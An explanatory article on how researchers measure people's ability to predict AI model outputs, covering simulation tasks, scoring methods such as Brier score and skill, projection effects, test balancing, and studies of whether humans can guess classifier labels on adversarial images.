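# Human baselines for predicting AI system behaviour: how they are measured and whether they can be raised

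## What a human baseline for predicting an AI system is

A human baseline for predicting an AI system is how often people correctly predict what the system will do on inputs they have not seen it handle. Researchers use it mostly as a reference point. For example, they can test whether an explanation or a training session helps people predict a model's behaviour by comparing people's accuracy with and without it.

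In a simple version of the task, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, sees a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Without seeing an AI model's answer to the same question, the worker tries to pick it from the 1,000 answers the model can give, whether or not it is correct. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) ran this experiment in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, using a 2016 visual question answering model nicknamed Vicki. Its errors follow patterns that a newcomer would not guess. Asked about the colour of a small object, it may give the dominant colour of the whole picture. Asked what the people are doing in a picture with no people, it still names an activity. Workers who had never seen any of the model's answers predicted correctly about 21% of the time.

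### The prediction tasks

The target model is the model whose behaviour people try to predict. Picking Vicki's exact answer is an example of forward simulation, in which the participant gets a new input and predicts the target model's output on it. The same researchers also tested failure prediction, a coarser task in which workers predicted only whether Vicki would answer correctly.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, express the difference in symbols. Let f(x) be the true answer for an input x, and g(x) the target model's answer. The model's error z(x) is 1 where f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 otherwise. In forward simulation a person predicts g(x), in failure prediction they predict z(x), and when doing the task themselves they give f(x). The paper reviews 32 human studies of explanations and fits every quantitative measure of understanding under one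 of these three functions. If a task has only two possible answers, anyone who knows two of the values can work out the third. But Vicki has 1,000 possible answers, so a worker who knows the right answer and knows that Vicki will get it wrong still has 999 candidates for Vicki's answer.

In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an input and the target model's output on it, then predicts the output on a changed version of that input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with a small neural network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The network had classed one review as positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." An algorithm swapped a few words to make "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two," and students had to predict whether the network would still class it as positive. It did, and three out of six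 students got this right before seeing any explanation.

With language models, the changed input is often a related question. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. Most readers would then expect GPT-4 to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no.

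Simulatability is the degree to which an observer can predict a model's outputs. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave an early and stricter definition, which required that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton points out that even a linear model fails this standard if it has enough terms, and modern language models fall far short of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed testing simulatability on people through forward and counterfactual simulation experiments. In their counterfactual task, participants say how the input would have to change to produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal reversed this task by having people predict the output for an input that has already been edited, which is easier to run at scale.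 *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still use Hase and Bansal's version.

Starting with Doshi-Velez and Kim, researchers have usually defined these tasks as ones in which the participant receives both an input and an explanation of the model. A human baseline doesn't require the explanation, which is one of several kinds of help a participant might get. To judge whether an explanation helps, a researcher needs to know how well people do without it.

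### Five conditions that fix the number

A human baseline is people's accuracy on one of these tasks, stated together with five conditions: who makes the predictions, what they have seen of the model beforehand, what help they have, which inputs they are given, and what form their answers take. Changing any one of these conditions changes the accuracy, often by a lot.

The table gives an example for each. Most of the figures are for Vicki and come from the 2018 experiments and *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same project. The row on help comes from Hase and Bansal, whose students also predicted the outputs of a small network that classifies people by whether they earn over $50,000 a year, based on personal records. The students were helped by LIME, a method that estimates how much each feature of an input affected the output, and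 in which direction.

| Condition that changes | One setting | Another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who predicts (Vicki, right or wrong) | a computer vision researcher from another specialty: 60% | a researcher in visual question answering: 80% |
| What they have seen (Vicki, exact answer) | nothing: 21.27% | 50 of its answers, each revealed after a guess: 51.11% |
| What help they have (income model) | examples without explanations: 70.74% | the same with LIME explanations: about 11 points higher |
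| Which inputs (Vicki, exact answer) | seven questions with random photographs: 21.27% | 1,000 pairs drawn from common questions, 700 with a fitting photograph: 24.81% |
| What form the answer takes (Vicki, untrained workers) | right or wrong: 62.66% | exact answer: 21.27% |

The comparison between researchers is an anecdote about two individuals who took a shortened test, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues present it as one. The comparison of answer forms is confounded because the right-or-wrong test used photographs that fitted the question, while the exact-answer test used random ones. This probably doesn't account for much of the 41-point gap, since a blind guess is right half the time in the right-or-wrong test and once in a thousand in the exact-answer test. The difference in results between the two sets of inputs is small and may be partly due to chance.

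Inputs can matter a good deal more than that row suggests. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had people predict image classifiers after studying some examples with the classifier's outputs and no explanations. After the first round of study, people were right 55.7% of the time on photographs of huskies and wolves, 70.1% on leaves, and 58.8% on a set of everyday photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. (The classifier differed between the sets too, so this is not a pure effect of inputs.)

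There is therefore no single figure for how well humans predict AI, or even for how well they predict Vicki. "People predict this model 60% of the time" is incomplete, like a running time without a distance. Very different baselines from two papers can also be consistent with each other.

### Two other human scores

Many published comparisons of people and AI systems measure something else, and it is easy to read them as baselines of this kind.

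The most common human baseline is human performance on the task the model performs. On the dataset used for the Vicki experiments, people answer 83.3% of questions correctly and Vicki answers 62.2% correctly. These figures measure accuracy against the true answer, f(x), not how well a person could predict Vicki's output. Being good at the task may even hinder prediction, since the hard part is foreseeing answers that no sensible person would give.

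Skill at a task can be mistaken for skill at predicting the network that performs it. Suppose someone judges the tone of film reviews perfectly, knows nothing about Hase and Bansal's network, and always predicts that it will give the correct label. Their predictions would be right whenever the network is, which was 80.93% of the time on ordinary test reviews. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by choosing reviews so that the network was wrong on half of them, which reduces the strategy's accuracy to 50%.

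The other score measures how well people predict the next word of ordinary text. Language models learn by doing this task, assigning probabilities to a passage's next token, which is a word or part of one. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI safety group Redwood Research, compared people with models. Players on a website guessed each token in a random stretch of web text, seeing the correct one before moving to the next. Sixty players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, was right 56% of the time, and a model with about a thousandth of its parameters beat every player. Practice made little difference, even among the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each over roughly five hours of play. They ended up between 26% and 32%.

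Part of the gap came from the awkward way tokenization splits text, and it narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only whole-word tokens. In a second game, players judged which of two tokens was more likely and by how much. People again did worse than small models, although the researchers attributed some of this to people being bad at stating calibrated probabilities.

Redwood's game measures how well people predict human-written text, not how well they predict GPT-3. Its answer key is what the human author wrote, whereas the key in forward simulation would be GPT-3's top guess. The two keys differ on the 44% of tokens that GPT-3 got wrong. A player who predicted one of those wrong guesses would get no credit in Redwood's game but full credit in forward simulation. If the players and GPT-3 faced the same tokens, the players, who were right 29% of the time, could have matched the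 guess of GPT-3, which was right 56% of the time, on anywhere from 0% to 73% of tokens. The upper limit assumes that GPT-3 was right whenever the player was, and that the player made the same mistake whenever GPT-3 was wrong. GPT-3 is out of date, but the difference between answer keys applies equally to its successors.

The result may still bear on prediction indirectly. Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that people who study a language model should expect it to have more knowledge of the text than they do. A person who doesn't know how frequent certain rare surnames are, for example, will have trouble predicting outputs that depend on it. This is a reason to suspect that people are poor at forward simulation of language models. Testing that would require asking people what a model will output and comparing their answers with its actual output.

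### Why interpretability research needs the baseline

Interpretability research tries to work out how trained models arrive at their outputs. Its products, such as heat maps over images or descriptions of internal components, are meant to help people understand the models, but it is hard to tell whether they do. Asking people to rate the explanations may not settle this, because Hase and Bansal found no evidence that such ratings correspond to correct predictions of the model's behaviour.

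Prediction is a firmer test of understanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it. Colin and colleagues argue directly for the link between understanding and prediction. Their classifier told huskies from wolves mostly by the background, which was snow or grass. Anyone who understands that rule can apply it to a new photograph, such as one of a wolf on the "husky" background, and correctly predict the classifier's output. So if a method has conveyed the rule, people who used the method should predict new outputs better than similar people who did not.

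The second group is the baseline, and without it the first group's score means little. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that an observer can often guess the output from the input alone, so a high score alone doesn't show that the explanation helped. Colin and colleagues therefore divide the first group's accuracy by the baseline's. In the first round with huskies and wolves, people who had studied one type of heat map reached 77.6% against the baseline of 55.7%, a ratio of about 1.4. On the everyday photographs, none of the six methods they tried beat the baseline overall. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that the field has tended to compare its tools with each other and leave out simpler alternatives.

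### Whether prediction shows understanding

There is a serious objection to all this, which is that prediction is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding.

Accurate prediction may not be sufficient for understanding. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) summarises a common view in recent epistemology that understanding something means seeing why it is so, not just knowing that it is. Vicki usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph shows. A worker who notices this will predict those answers well but may not know why Vicki gives them. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) makes a similar point about science, observing that machine learning can predict a phenomenon while leaving open whether anyone understands it.

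*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) gives the example of three bodies moving under each other's gravity. Physicists know the laws completely, but Newton's equations have no general solution that gives the bodies' positions. Similarly, someone might know what every part of a large network does and still be unable to predict its output.

Both points seem right, and they count against some of the stronger claims in this literature. Hase and Bansal write that being able to predict a model's outputs indicates that a person understands why the model produces them. That claim is too strong when the test inputs are much like the ones people practised on, because a memorised habit would let them predict the outputs just as well.

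The case for the baseline can rest on a weaker claim, that understanding a model's behaviour normally gives a person some advantage in predicting it. The three-body example is consistent with this claim. A person who knows the law of gravity cannot work out where the bodies will be in a million years, but will easily beat someone who has never heard of gravity at predicting where they will be tomorrow, and the comparison requires only that advantage. The worry about habits can be partly addressed through the choice of inputs. Changed inputs can include cases where the habit and the underlying rule lead to different predictions, and people who know only the habit will start to fail on those cases. *Coherent Without Grounding* treats telling apart the contexts where a pattern holds from those where it fails as a mark of understanding. The paper applies this criterion to AI systems, but it fits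 people just as well.

A method may leave people no better at prediction while its advocates maintain that it still gives understanding. The definition in Sharkey and colleagues allows for this, since the method might help engineers control or redesign a model, which would need a separate test. Philosophers have not settled whether there is also a kind of understanding that doesn't show up in any practical task. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) finds no consensus on which account of understanding suits AI explanations, and suggests that understanding how outputs relate to inputs may be enough for most users in many situations. Prediction tests measure that kind of understanding fairly directly.

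## How the baseline is measured and what it is compared with

### Choosing inputs and recording the model's answers

If researchers draw the inputs for a prediction experiment at random from the model's ordinary use, the result estimates how well people would predict the model in that use. If they choose inputs that are difficult or that the model gets wrong, the result applies only to similar inputs. When the set is small, a few unusual inputs can also skew the result. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had people predict the outputs of two classifiers that sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. They divided participants into five cohorts with different test reviews so that a few reviews could not decide the outcome.

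The researchers then run the target model on every input and record what it does. A classifier like Hase and Bansal's film-review network gives the same output each time, so one run is enough. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a temperature of 0 removes most of it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a study of whether language models can induce beliefs in others, set the temperature to 0 for five of its six models. The sixth was GPT-5, whose temperature users can't set.

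Where a model's answers still vary randomly, researchers can sample repeatedly. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 independent answers per model on each task, sampled at a temperature of 1, and discarded those with no clear choice under a rule fixed in advance. That rule suits a study of the choices themselves, but in a prediction experiment it would be better to keep refusals and unclear answers as a separate category, because they are part of the behaviour that people are trying to predict.

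Repeated samples also show how predictable the model is. If it answers yes to a question in 70 of 100 runs, nobody can expect to predict a single new answer correctly more than about 70% of the time, however well they understand the model. An experimenter who recorded only one run would not see this limit and might blame the participants. Experimenters can address this by scoring participants against the model's most common answer or by asking them for a probability. A hundred runs give the share of yes answers only to within about ten percentage points either way, so the most common answer may still be uncertain when the split is nearly even.

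### Participants, instructions and pay

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations involved probabilities. They screened out two who did badly on a test of whether they understood the task, and dropped the data of another who finished extremely fast. Arora and colleagues used Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with at least 500 completed jobs and a 99% approval rate. In a short recruitment test, they removed anyone who guessed within five seconds, which they considered too little time to read a review. Filters like these are sensible, but they mean the baseline describes careful and fairly experienced participants, and the general public might do worse.

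Participants also need to understand that their task is to predict the model's answer, not to answer the question themselves. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, call the model a "robot" and tell participants to predict the robot's answer, whatever they believe themselves. Participants rate their confidence from 1 to 5, make a guess, and write a short justification. The researchers can use the justifications to check whether participants followed the instruction.

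Researchers also choose whether participants may skip inputs. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input. If people can skip the hard ones, their accuracy covers only the inputs they felt sure about, and an explanation that helps with a few narrow cases will look better than it is.

Studies differ in whether they pay participants for accuracy. Hase and Bansal paid $15 an hour regardless of results. Arora and colleagues paid $20 for a session of about 90 minutes, plus 10 cents for each correct guess. Each participant saw 30 reviews, so perfect prediction would have earned at most $1.50 more, on average, than tossing a coin. (Participants could earn more from a separate editing task.) When incentives are this weak, a low baseline may partly reflect low effort.

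### Keeping practice and earlier exposure out of the test

Participants who practise first have to be tested on new items. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that tested predictions on the same items they had explained, so the explanations could reveal the answers. In their own forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new ones without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and repeated the test. Some found it hard to remember what they had learned. Arora and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by giving participants one test review after every two practice reviews.

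Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations alone. This seems too strong, since participants also saw the examples again and took the test a second time. A control group that goes through every stage without explanations would solve this problem. Arora and colleagues had such a group and randomly assigned people to it.

An untrained baseline also requires participants who haven't already learned about the model elsewhere. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) faced a similar difficulty because it asked people to forecast scientific advances that had already happened. It told them to skip any question where they thought they recognised the paper or result behind it, which relies on people noticing and admitting what they recognise. With a popular chatbot, skipping single questions wouldn't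 be enough, because a regular user has a general sense of how it answers. Researchers can ask about past use before the test, keep regular users out of the untrained group, and report those users' results separately. The same applies to people returning from an earlier round. Ten of Hase and Bansal's participants took the test twice, although the second time they got a different dataset and explanation method.

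### Accuracy, Brier score and skill

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the model's recorded output. For n inputs,

a = (number of inputs where the prediction equals g(x)) / n,

where g(x) is again the model's answer to input x.

Accuracy gives the same credit to a confident prediction and a hesitant one. If participants state probabilities, researchers can use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and what happened:

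B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that the model will answer yes to question i, and oᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A participant who says 90% on a question scores 0.01 if the model answers yes and 0.81 if it answers no. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The Brier score works well for a model whose answers vary. If the model answers yes with probability q, a participant who gives yes a probability of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the participant's error. The second comes from the model's randomness, so participants can't reduce it by understanding the model better. It is 0.21 for the question that gets a yes in 70% of runs.

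In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 246 people predicted how a chatbot would behave on six traits, including empathy and sycophancy, from the instructions its creator had given it. These predictions are a matter of degree, so the natural score is the size of the error. A percentage correct would leave out how far off each prediction was.

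Skill measures how far accuracy rises above what someone could get without understanding the model:

s = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where c is the accuracy of some simple comparison strategy. Skill is 0 for a participant who only equals that strategy, 1 for one who is always right, and negative for one who does worse than the strategy. For Brier scores, where 0 is perfect, the equivalent is 1 − B/B_c, with B_c the score of the comparison strategy. The formula for s has the same form as Cohen's kappa, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used to measure whether people and image classifiers make mistakes on the same pictures.

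Skill becomes unstable when c is close to 1. If the comparison strategy is right 95% of the time, a change of one percentage point in accuracy changes skill by 0.2, so it is best to report accuracy alongside skill.

### What to compare the score with

The simplest comparison value is chance, or 1/k for a question with k possible answers. The number of options affects how results look. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people on picture questions that originally had two to five options, so chance ranged from 50% down to 20%. They cut every question to two options to make the scores comparable. When they restored the original options for a subset, people's accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

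The constant guess is always the model's most common answer, whatever the input. Its accuracy is the share of inputs on which the model gives that answer. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, a participant who predicts its answers with 88% accuracy has done worse than someone who always guesses yes.

Guessing the model's most common answer to each question is a harder baseline to beat than giving the same guess throughout the test. Suppose a test has two questions, each paired with the same number of photographs. The model answers no for 90% of the photographs on one question and yes for 80% on the other. It answers no 55% of the time overall, so always guessing no is right 55% of the time. Guessing no for the first question and yes for the second is right 85% of the time, without looking at any photographs. Untrained people don't know the model's usual answers, so they shouldn't be expected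 to reach 85%. People who have practised should be compared with this baseline, because it separates those who have learned how the photograph affects the answer from those who have learned only what the model usually answers.

Experiments suggest that people fall back on projection, which means predicting that a model will give the answer they would give themselves. Suppose a model answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and a participant who knows nothing about it uses his own answers as predictions and is right on 90% of the questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. Their answers also match when both are wrong, because there are only two possible answers. He therefore predicts the model's answer correctly 74% of the time, but this accuracy is not evidence that he understands the model.

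The table compares a hypothetical participant who predicts correctly 80% of the time with each of the four comparison values. In this hypothetical case, the model in the two-question test is also right on 80% of items, and people who answer for themselves are right on 90%.

| Comparison value | Strategy | Accuracy of the strategy | Participant's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | toss a coin | 50% | 0.60 |
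| Constant guess | always say no | 55% | 0.56 |
| Projection | give one's own answer | 74% | 0.23 |
| Constant guess for each question | no to one question, yes to the other | 85% | −0.33 |

The same 80% can therefore look impressive or poor. In counterfactual simulation, predictors may also assume that the change to the input makes no difference and repeat the model's original answer. Hong and Roth measure how often predictors do this, and are particularly concerned about it when the original answer was wrong.

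### When errors are not independent

The 74% figure assumes that the participant's errors are independent of the model's. He matches the model 90% of the time if all his mistakes fall on questions it also gets wrong, and 70% of the time if none do. When questions have more than two possible answers, a shared mistake counts as a match only if the two wrong answers are the same.

For older image classifiers, errors were sometimes close to independent of people's errors. Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors of people and 2010s networks overlapped about as much as expected by chance on line drawings and on pictures with swapped textures. Kang and colleagues tested 20 more recent models that answer questions about pictures. Those built on a language model tended to fail on the same items as people who viewed the pictures at their own pace, and on average the overlap was greater than accuracy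 alone would produce. For models like these, the formula will probably understate how well projection works.

A safer method is to measure projection directly. Researchers ask a similar group of people to answer the questions for themselves, then score those answers against the model's outputs as though they were predictions. This requires more participants but no assumption about errors, and it also works for questions without a correct answer.

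The formula is still useful as a rough check on published results. People can tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, while Arora and colleagues' two classifiers were right 87.8% and 89.8% of the time. If people's errors were independent of the classifiers' errors, people who used their own judgments as predictions would match each classifier about 58% of the time. The groups without explanations predicted the classifiers with 53.1% and 57.1% accuracy, even though they saw the classifier's output after each guess. The 60% comes from an earlier study with other participants, so small differences mean little, but there is no sign that people did better than they would have by projection. Arora and colleagues chose this task partly because people have few firm ideas about which reviews are fake, so their own opinions would interfere less with prediction.

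### Balancing the items

Researchers can also make projection useless by choosing items so that the model is right on exactly half of them. The participant who is right 90% of the time then matches the model on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of items, and he would get the same 50% whatever his own accuracy.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) used this design with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Participants saw the beginning of a text and two candidates for the next word, such as "himself" and "herself", and chose the one that GPT-2 was more likely to have predicted. The researchers used 20 pairs of easily confused words. Ten graduate students in machine learning each worked through ten pairs, with 40 sentences per pair, which gave 4,000 predictions. To stop participants from succeeding by always choosing the same word or the true one, the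 researchers made each word in a pair the true continuation equally often and had GPT-2 be right in half the cases.

Without explanations, the students predicted GPT-2's choice correctly 61.38% of the time. They scored 74.50% on sentences where GPT-2 was right and 48.25% where it was wrong. The overall score is above 50%, which suggests that they knew something about GPT-2, but they may have just picked the word they thought correct. Such projection would score 50% overall only if people were equally good at both kinds of sentence, and sentences that mislead a language model may be hard for people too. Projection would produce exactly these scores if the students found the true word 74.50% of the time where GPT-2 was right and 51.75% of the time where it was wrong, which is quite plausible. The balanced design lowers the score that projection can achieve, but only a record of the students'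 own answers could rule projection out.

Another reason not to treat 61.38% as an untrained baseline is that participants probably had a chance to learn as they went through the 40 sentences for each pair. The example screen in Yin and Neubig's paper shows "Correct!" after an answer.

Hase and Bansal's version is a little stricter. They used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so the constant guess also scores 50%. Balancing the true answers and the model's correctness separately doesn't guarantee this, because a model that always says yes is right on half of a balanced set, and always guessing yes would predict it every time. Hase and Bansal also checked beforehand that participants understood the balancing, since people would otherwise reasonably expect a working model to be right most of the time and score lower as a result.

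The main drawback of balancing is that it makes the test less realistic. Hase and Bansal's film-review network is usually right on ordinary reviews, so a test in which it is wrong on half of them doesn't show well how often a user would predict it correctly. Researchers can partly correct for this by reporting accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers, as Yin and Neubig do, and then weighting the two figures by how often the model is normally right and wrong. If GPT-2 had been right on 80% of the sentences and the students had done as well on each kind as before, their accuracy would have been 0.8 × 74.50 + 0.2 × 48.25, or about 69%. But they might have predicted differently with a more reliable model.

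Balancing a test between questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong becomes harder as models improve. If a model scores 98%, researchers need about 2,500 inputs with known answers to find 50 mistakes. Some of these apparent mistakes will be errors in the answer key. If 1% of the key is wrong and the model answers those questions correctly, they make up half of its apparent mistakes, and people get credit for predicting mistakes the model didn't make.

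In counterfactual simulation, balancing can distort the inputs. Hase and Bansal arranged for half of the edited inputs to change the network's output, and they note that such edits are difficult to generate without producing unnatural text. One of their altered reviews contains the phrase "vibrant with devoid events". They defend these inputs because the network does something with them and they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour. This is reasonable for a test of understanding but less so for an estimate of everyday prediction, for which a natural sample with projection measured separately seems better.

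### What a published baseline should report

Recent guidance on human baselines mostly concerns people doing the same task as an AI model, but much of it also applies to prediction. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes common pitfalls in comparing people with machine learning systems and proposes principles for avoiding them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses similar concerns with a checklist for AI developers who publish tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on a 2025 paper about human baselines by Wei and colleagues.

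At a minimum, McCaslin and colleagues want a report to give the number of participants, their qualifications, a summary of their scores, the time they had, and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how the researchers recruited and motivated people, how long a typical question actually took, the uncertainty in the scores, and any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues ask about motivation partly because a poorly run human test produces an artificially low baseline, which in their field overstates the danger of a model. In prediction research, a baseline that is too low can make an explanation or a training course look more useful than it is.

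Practice falls well short of this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the checklist and finds noticeable differences. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering. They found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. In their own experiment, people's accuracy on the same questions varied by 14 points depending on how long they saw the picture and whether they read the question first. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who knew the question and could take their time.

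A baseline's margin of error should account for the fact that many predictions can come from few people. Hase and Bansal collected 1,144 responses on film reviews and estimated accuracy at 62.67% before participants saw explanations. If every response were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points. They instead resampled both participants and reviews, because some people are better predictors and some reviews are easier to predict, and got a margin of about 7 points.

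A prediction baseline needs some details that aren't on these checklists for human tests. Readers need to know which version of the target model the researchers used and with what settings, how often the model was right on the test items, what participants had already seen of it, and how the simple comparison strategies would have scored.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of recruitment, although its participants predicted the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, not the behaviour of an AI model. The study recruited a group of experts separate from those who had written the questions. It reports that 74.4% of this group held doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees (percentages consistent with a group of 39), and lists the participants' countries and main fields. The researchers matched people to questions across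 33 specialities and published the matching, which shows zoology among the fields of the people assigned to laser physics. This may just reflect someone with several specialities, but a phrase like "domain experts" would have hidden it.

Sehwag and colleagues also asked the experts to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. They therefore knew quite well which of their predictions to trust, which the average alone doesn't show.

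## What untrained people go by when they predict a model

People who have never studied a model often use projection, expecting it to give the answer they would give themselves. They also generalise from what they have seen the model do, so someone who has watched a chatbot solve a physics problem may trust it with algebra. Researchers have tested both habits, and each works in some circumstances and fails badly in others.

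### Projection on images that fool classifiers

Adversarial images look like a hard case for projection. Researchers make them by adjusting an image until a classifier gives it the wrong label, often with high confidence. Some are abstract patterns, such as lines that a classifier labels "baseball". Others are ordinary photographs with a small disturbance added, so that a daisy gets the label "jaguar". *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could guess these labels, including those for images that earlier researchers had called unrecognisable to humans.

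"Humans can decipher adversarial images" (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments with 1,800 workers on Mechanical Turk. In seven of them, the researchers told workers that a machine names what it finds in pictures, that it sometimes gives surprising answers, and that their job was to guess its answer. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that had fooled AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. For each pattern, workers chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from one of the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

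Random labels are often easy to rule out. A worker may prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob just because bagels are that colour. So in the second experiment, the alternative was the label AlexNet ranked second, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement was lower, at about 62%. When other workers chose from all 48 labels, they matched AlexNet on about 10% of the patterns, roughly five times the chance rate.

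In the most revealing experiment, a new group saw the same patterns and the same 48 labels but were asked only "What is this?", with no mention of the machine. Their answers matched AlexNet's 9.96% of the time, compared with 10.12% for the group trying to predict the machine, so being told to think like a machine made no measurable difference. This is what we would expect if the predictors were just choosing the label they thought fit best. Some of them may have tried to model AlexNet, but if so, it didn't improve the group's predictions.

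Zhou and Firestone suggest why the two kinds of answer might coincide. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier can only pick whichever of its labels fits best. People who must choose from a list end up doing the same.

### How much of the agreement survives

Zhou and Firestone reported average agreement only for the first experiment. Their main measure was the share of workers who matched the machine more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure makes agreement look stronger than it was. With 48 patterns and 48 labels, chance gives one match on average, so a worker with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. Under the same rule, about 45% of workers who couldn't see the patterns would also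 count as agreeing. Of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels, nobody matched AlexNet on even half the patterns.

The table shows the averages that Dujmović and colleagues recalculated from the original data. The last column converts them to skill over chance, using the formula from the previous section.

| Images | What workers chose between | Average agreement | Chance | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
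| Abstract patterns | the machine's label and a random one | 74.18% | 50% | 0.48 |
| Abstract patterns | the machine's first and second choices | 61.59% | 50% | 0.23 |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, predicting the machine | 10.12% | 2.08% | 0.08 |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 9.96% | 2.08% | 0.08 |
| Coloured static | eight images, to match a given label | 28.97% | 12.5% | 0.19 |
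| Altered handwritten digits | the nine digits other than the original | 16% | 11.11% | 0.06 |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | the machine's label and a random one | 73.49% | 50% | 0.47 |
| 3D objects with an altered texture | the machine's label and a random one | 59.55% | 50% | 0.19 |

The digits are informative because workers couldn't simply report what they saw. An altered 4 still looks like a 4 to most people, but 4 wasn't among the options, and workers barely beat chance at guessing which digit the network had chosen instead. They did much better on photographs with an altered patch, even though the original object wasn't an option there either. The patch sometimes looks like a small version of the object the machine named. People seem to go by visible resemblance, and they do well when there is some.

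Accuracy on the static images rose over the eight trials, which Zhou and Firestone take as a sign that people could learn to decipher such images. But workers saw the same eight images throughout, so some of the rise may have come from ruling out images they had already used.

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five experiments. In the first, 200 people saw ten of the abstract patterns and chose among four labels for each, so chance agreement with the classifier was 25%. Half of the people saw the classifier's label alongside three random ones, and they chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. The other half saw alternatives that shared some visible feature with the pattern, and they chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time. For example, the classifier labels a pattern containing a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which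 all fit the curve about as well. The classifier had all these labels available too, but gave its own choice more than 99% confidence.

The second experiment kept the random labels but changed the images. Each label had five patterns, and a separate group had picked the ones that looked most and least like the named object. People who saw the best patterns agreed with the classifier well above chance, and people who saw the worst agreed less often than chance, although the classifier was equally confident about both. Agreement was at or near chance for patterns that had fooled a digit classifier, and at chance for static images that the researchers generated. Images that fooled ten networks at once were no easier for people, and agreement on them fell slightly below chance when the rival labels shared visible features.

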